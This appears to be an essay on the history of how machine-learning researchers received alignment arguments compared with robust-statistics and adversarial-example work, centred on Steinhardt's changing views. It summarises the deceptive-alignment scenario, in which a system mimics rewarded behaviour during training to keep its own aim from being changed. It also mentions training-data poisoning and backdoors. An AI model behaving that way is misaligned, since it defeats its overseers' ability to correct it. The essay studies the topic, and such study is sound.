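The filter's inventors did not have to persuade statisticians that their problem mattered, because Huber had complained about it in 1997. List-decodable learning is a better test of whether work must answer an established question to attract interest. Few people had asked what an algorithm can learn when most of its data is corrupted, yet STOC published the first strong results, and three other groups had posted improvements by the end of 2017. But the question was close to established ones, and theorists could attack it with tools they already had.

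Research on adversarial examples also grew quickly, though it had no old question to answer. Biggio (2025), in *Wild Patterns*, objects to histories that start the study of machine learning security in 2014. He traces preliminary work to 2004–2006, and in 2012 he and his colleagues published an attack that poisoned the training data of a standard type of classifier. ICML gave that paper its Test of Time award in 2022, so the conference has honoured research on corrupted data that was known for an attack rather than a guarantee. But Gilmer and colleagues note that the later papers on small changes to images mostly developed without close connections to this older field. Researchers were more likely drawn by a startling failure that they could reproduce on their own models.

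Alignment had neither an established field nor a failure that researchers could reproduce. Steinhardt told Muehlhauser in January 2014 that academics often recognise a problem as important but don't work on it because they don't think the tools exist yet. He recommended showing them a well-identified "next core difficulty" instead of arguing that a whole area matters in the long run.

Yudkowsky had a less flattering explanation for the lack of good academic work. In October 2013 he said that people who invented schemes for safe AI didn't try to break them the way any computer security expert would. Karnofsky answered that people often say foolish things about a subject before it becomes a field and get much better once they take it seriously. Steinhardt added that his adviser shouted at him for not criticising his own ideas enough, so at least one academic had the skill Yudkowsky found missing.

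### Systems that did not exist yet

In a series of posts that began with *More Is Different for AI* (2022), Steinhardt described how his opinion had changed. He contrasted an engineering approach to the risks of machine learning, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced ones. Both treat misaligned goals as a problem, but an engineer might cite Facebook's recommendation system, while a philosopher might cite an argument about superintelligence. Steinhardt had started mostly on the engineering side, though he already had more sympathy for the philosophical approach than the median machine-learning researcher, whose sympathy he put at about 0%.

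He changed his mind partly because larger systems had acquired abilities that nobody had designed. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. It was not explicitly trained to translate, but its score for translating after seeing a few examples rose from 5 to 25 as the model grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters.

*ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* applies the lesson to deceptive alignment. Steinhardt imagines a system whose aim differs from what its designers reward. If the system pursues its aim during training, the rewards will gradually change that aim. If it cares enough about the future, its best plan is to preserve its aim by doing exactly what the designers reward until training ends.

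Steinhardt first thought this argument "pretty crazy and implausible". He later realised that he had reacted this way because existing systems lacked two abilities, long-term planning and an understanding of their own training. Since both could emerge with scale, he stopped trusting the reaction. He still found it unclear why training would produce a system with a fixed aim of its own, and he thought a system would probably learn what its designers wanted before it could make long-term plans. He also thought that complicated stories about the future almost always turn out wrong. He expected something like this story to happen, but with many details different.

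His account supports the view that the absence of the systems mattered. Opinion surveys fit this view too, since support for giving safety research more priority grew between 2016 and 2024 as systems improved. But scientists sometimes work on threats from machines that nobody has built. Cryptographers were designing defences against quantum computers long before one existed that could break a modern code. They could do so because they had an exact mathematical description of what such a computer could do. Nobody had an equivalent description of a deceptive AI, so the lack of a real one weakened the argument more.

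### Vocabulary and affiliation

Muehlhauser believed that researchers rejected MIRI's concerns because they had never seen the background arguments. In January 2014 Steinhardt told him that cultural distance and poor communication might be bigger obstacles. Steinhardt would start the case for safety with the harm that badly engineered systems can do and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. He disagreed with some of the first claims on MIRI's website, and thought researchers could care about safety without accepting them. He also thought Yudkowsky's writing was better at winning converts than at persuading sceptical academics.

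Muehlhauser had already drafted a pitch like Steinhardt's, about trustworthy autonomous programs. Some people disliked it because they feared it would draw researchers into work of almost no value. He saw some reason to agree at MIRI's workshops, where people who treated the problems as interesting mathematics could work all day on something close to MIRI's concerns and produce nothing useful for safety.

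In 2021 Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, explained in the Alignment Newsletter how he and his co-authors had written a paper for the machine-learning community. He wanted more than a third of that community to work on safety, and planned to win people over with interesting problems and the prospect of prestige instead of "alignment philosophy arguments". The paper avoided the term "AGI", which he considered a nonstarter for most academics. It left risks to human survival implicit or referred to "permanent catastrophe". He told the newsletter's readers how each problem related to those risks. For example, he said that studying backdoors is useful practice for detecting sudden changes in a system's behaviour.

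Hendrycks evidently thought vocabulary mattered a great deal, but it can't explain everyone's doubts. MIRI described all three of its visitors in October 2013 as members of the effective altruism community, a movement to which many people worried about AI belonged. They knew the vocabulary and had spent a day discussing the subject. Steinhardt and Amodei still found Yudkowsky's smile-maximising AI implausible, and Steinhardt dismissed it again on LessWrong in 2014. In January 2014 Steinhardt called long-term safety really important but still doubted that MIRI's work on decision theory was relevant. Tone may have mattered more to researchers who never considered the arguments.

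*What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* comes closer to an experiment. It first appeared as a forum post, and its author then hired someone to turn it into a document with academic references. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, published a later version in 2024. But the revision also tied the argument to research on deep learning, and ChatGPT had been released in the meantime, so better evidence or a more receptive audience could explain the acceptance just as well as the new format could.

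### Whether the audiences were ever the same

The two bodies of work mostly had different judges. Theorists decided whether the filter was correct and interesting, while machine-learning researchers gave their views on AI risk in surveys. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says modern AI has progressed largely through performance-driven iteration and experiment, without the theory that usually precedes reliable technology. People used to working that way might be indifferent to both worst-case theorems and worst-case stories. Companies that train language models apparently lack interest in the filter, which is consistent with this explanation.

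Steinhardt's figure of 0% sympathy was his impression, and it does not establish that the machine-learning audience was uniquely hostile to alignment. More than half of the researchers surveyed in 2023 called a closely related problem very important. They may have accepted the problem but disliked the philosophical way of arguing for it.

Steinhardt judged both subjects himself, so the contrast is not entirely an effect of comparing different people. In 2014 he wanted guarantees that held against an adversary, and he soon spent two years proving them for corrupted data. In the same period he thought alignment's extreme scenarios were a bad way to test a technique. Christiano, who also knew both kinds of work, made such scenarios the basis of his research. The difference in audience therefore explains some of the contrast in the published record, but not the disagreement between Steinhardt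 and Christiano.

The audiences have since moved closer together. In March 2025 Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, partly because he was frustrated by obstacles to publishing his research. He wrote in his announcement that AI will put everyone's safety and security at risk unless researchers make a lot of progress soon (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Explanations that the record cannot separate

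Most of the explanations predict the same outcome for the best-known cases, as the table shows.

| Work | Exact limit on the adversary | Others can check it | Established field | Existing systems | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2016 algorithms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Quick acceptance by theorists |
| Defences against small changes to images | Yes | Yes, but often badly | Only loosely | Yes | Thousands of papers, and criticism as unrealistic |
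| Ziegler and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Accepted by NeurIPS |
| Amodei and colleagues | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Friendly |
| Christiano and colleagues, on backdoors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by analogy | Accepted by a theory conference |
| MIRI's results of 2015–2016 | No adversary in most | Yes | No | No | Mostly unimpressed reviewers |
| *My research methodology* | No | No | No | No | Debate online, no conference record |

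The 2016 algorithms and Christiano's failure stories differ in every column of the table, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. The first three explanations are especially hard to separate, because there is usually no theorem to prove without an exact limit on the adversary, and a theory conference has little to judge without a theorem. The backdoor paper gained all three advantages at once, so it doesn't separate them either.

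The middle rows show that formality was not sufficient, since MIRI's reviewers could check its proofs and were still unimpressed. They also suggest that neither an exact limit nor a theorem was necessary, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had neither and got a friendly response. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also used familiar vocabulary and discussed ordinary machine learning, and either could explain why it did better than MIRI's results.

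Two inexpensive tests would help. One is to survey the same researchers about both worst-case data corruption and worst-case alignment arguments. The other is to give referees two versions of one alignment argument that differ only in vocabulary. There is no sign that anyone has tried either.

### Reasonable doubt or a failure of foresight

Explaining why researchers doubted these arguments doesn't settle whether their doubts were justified. In January 2014 Muehlhauser complained that AI researchers would tell him human-level AI was 300 years away, then admit they had never considered even basic evidence about the pace of progress. Steinhardt partly defended them. He said that even the best forecasters had a terrible record on distant technology, so a researcher would do better to work on the next difficulty, which was the same whether AI was 20 or 100 years away.

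Some later sceptics argued their case in detail. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that poorly supported assumptions about growth underlie the idea that self-improving AI will rapidly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This objection applies directly to Yudkowsky's position in 2013, which relied on a sudden jump in ability. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts the probability of that much-discussed failure below 1% for AI that transforms society. Even if both are right, AI could still cause a catastrophe in some other way.

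Steinhardt's 2022 posts make the strongest case for a failure of foresight. By his account, most machine-learning researchers would base a prediction 95% on data and 5% on philosophical argument. He considered that split unjustifiable because the data themselves showed that trends kept breaking. He recommended a split closer to half and half, and put his own at 70–30. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) argues for reasoning about systems that don't yet exist.

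A reader objected that all of Steinhardt's examples of sudden change came from engineering, and asked for evidence that philosophers had predicted anything better. Steinhardt replied that he wasn't claiming they had, only that each approach had strengths and limits. The objection was fair, since the failure of one method of prediction doesn't show that another works.

Both sides made predictions in the October 2013 transcript, which allows a small test. Yudkowsky asked who was working on how an AI could infer what it ought to value. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years. Six years later Steinhardt's group had a grant that covered the subject. Yudkowsky also didn't expect a series of gradually worsening AI accidents to warn people in advance, and said he would be much more optimistic if he did. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and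 the similar incidents other companies disclosed look like the beginning of such a series.

His opponents were no better at predicting what might go wrong. In 2013 Steinhardt found it implausible that a system would behave well only until circumstances changed, but by 2022 he took a failure much like that seriously. Karnofsky and Amodei had also thought it would be relatively easy to get people to act on safety. Company leaders, including Amodei, did begin to endorse a slower pace in 2026, but only after 13 years and several serious incidents.

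Doubting the particular stories was reasonable, and Steinhardt still doubted parts of them in 2022. Researchers who treated those doubts as a reason not to look into the subject are harder to defend. Steinhardt told Muehlhauser in 2014 that great confidence was hard to justify in either direction, and that people didn't have to be confident of a bad outcome to think the problem was worth working on.
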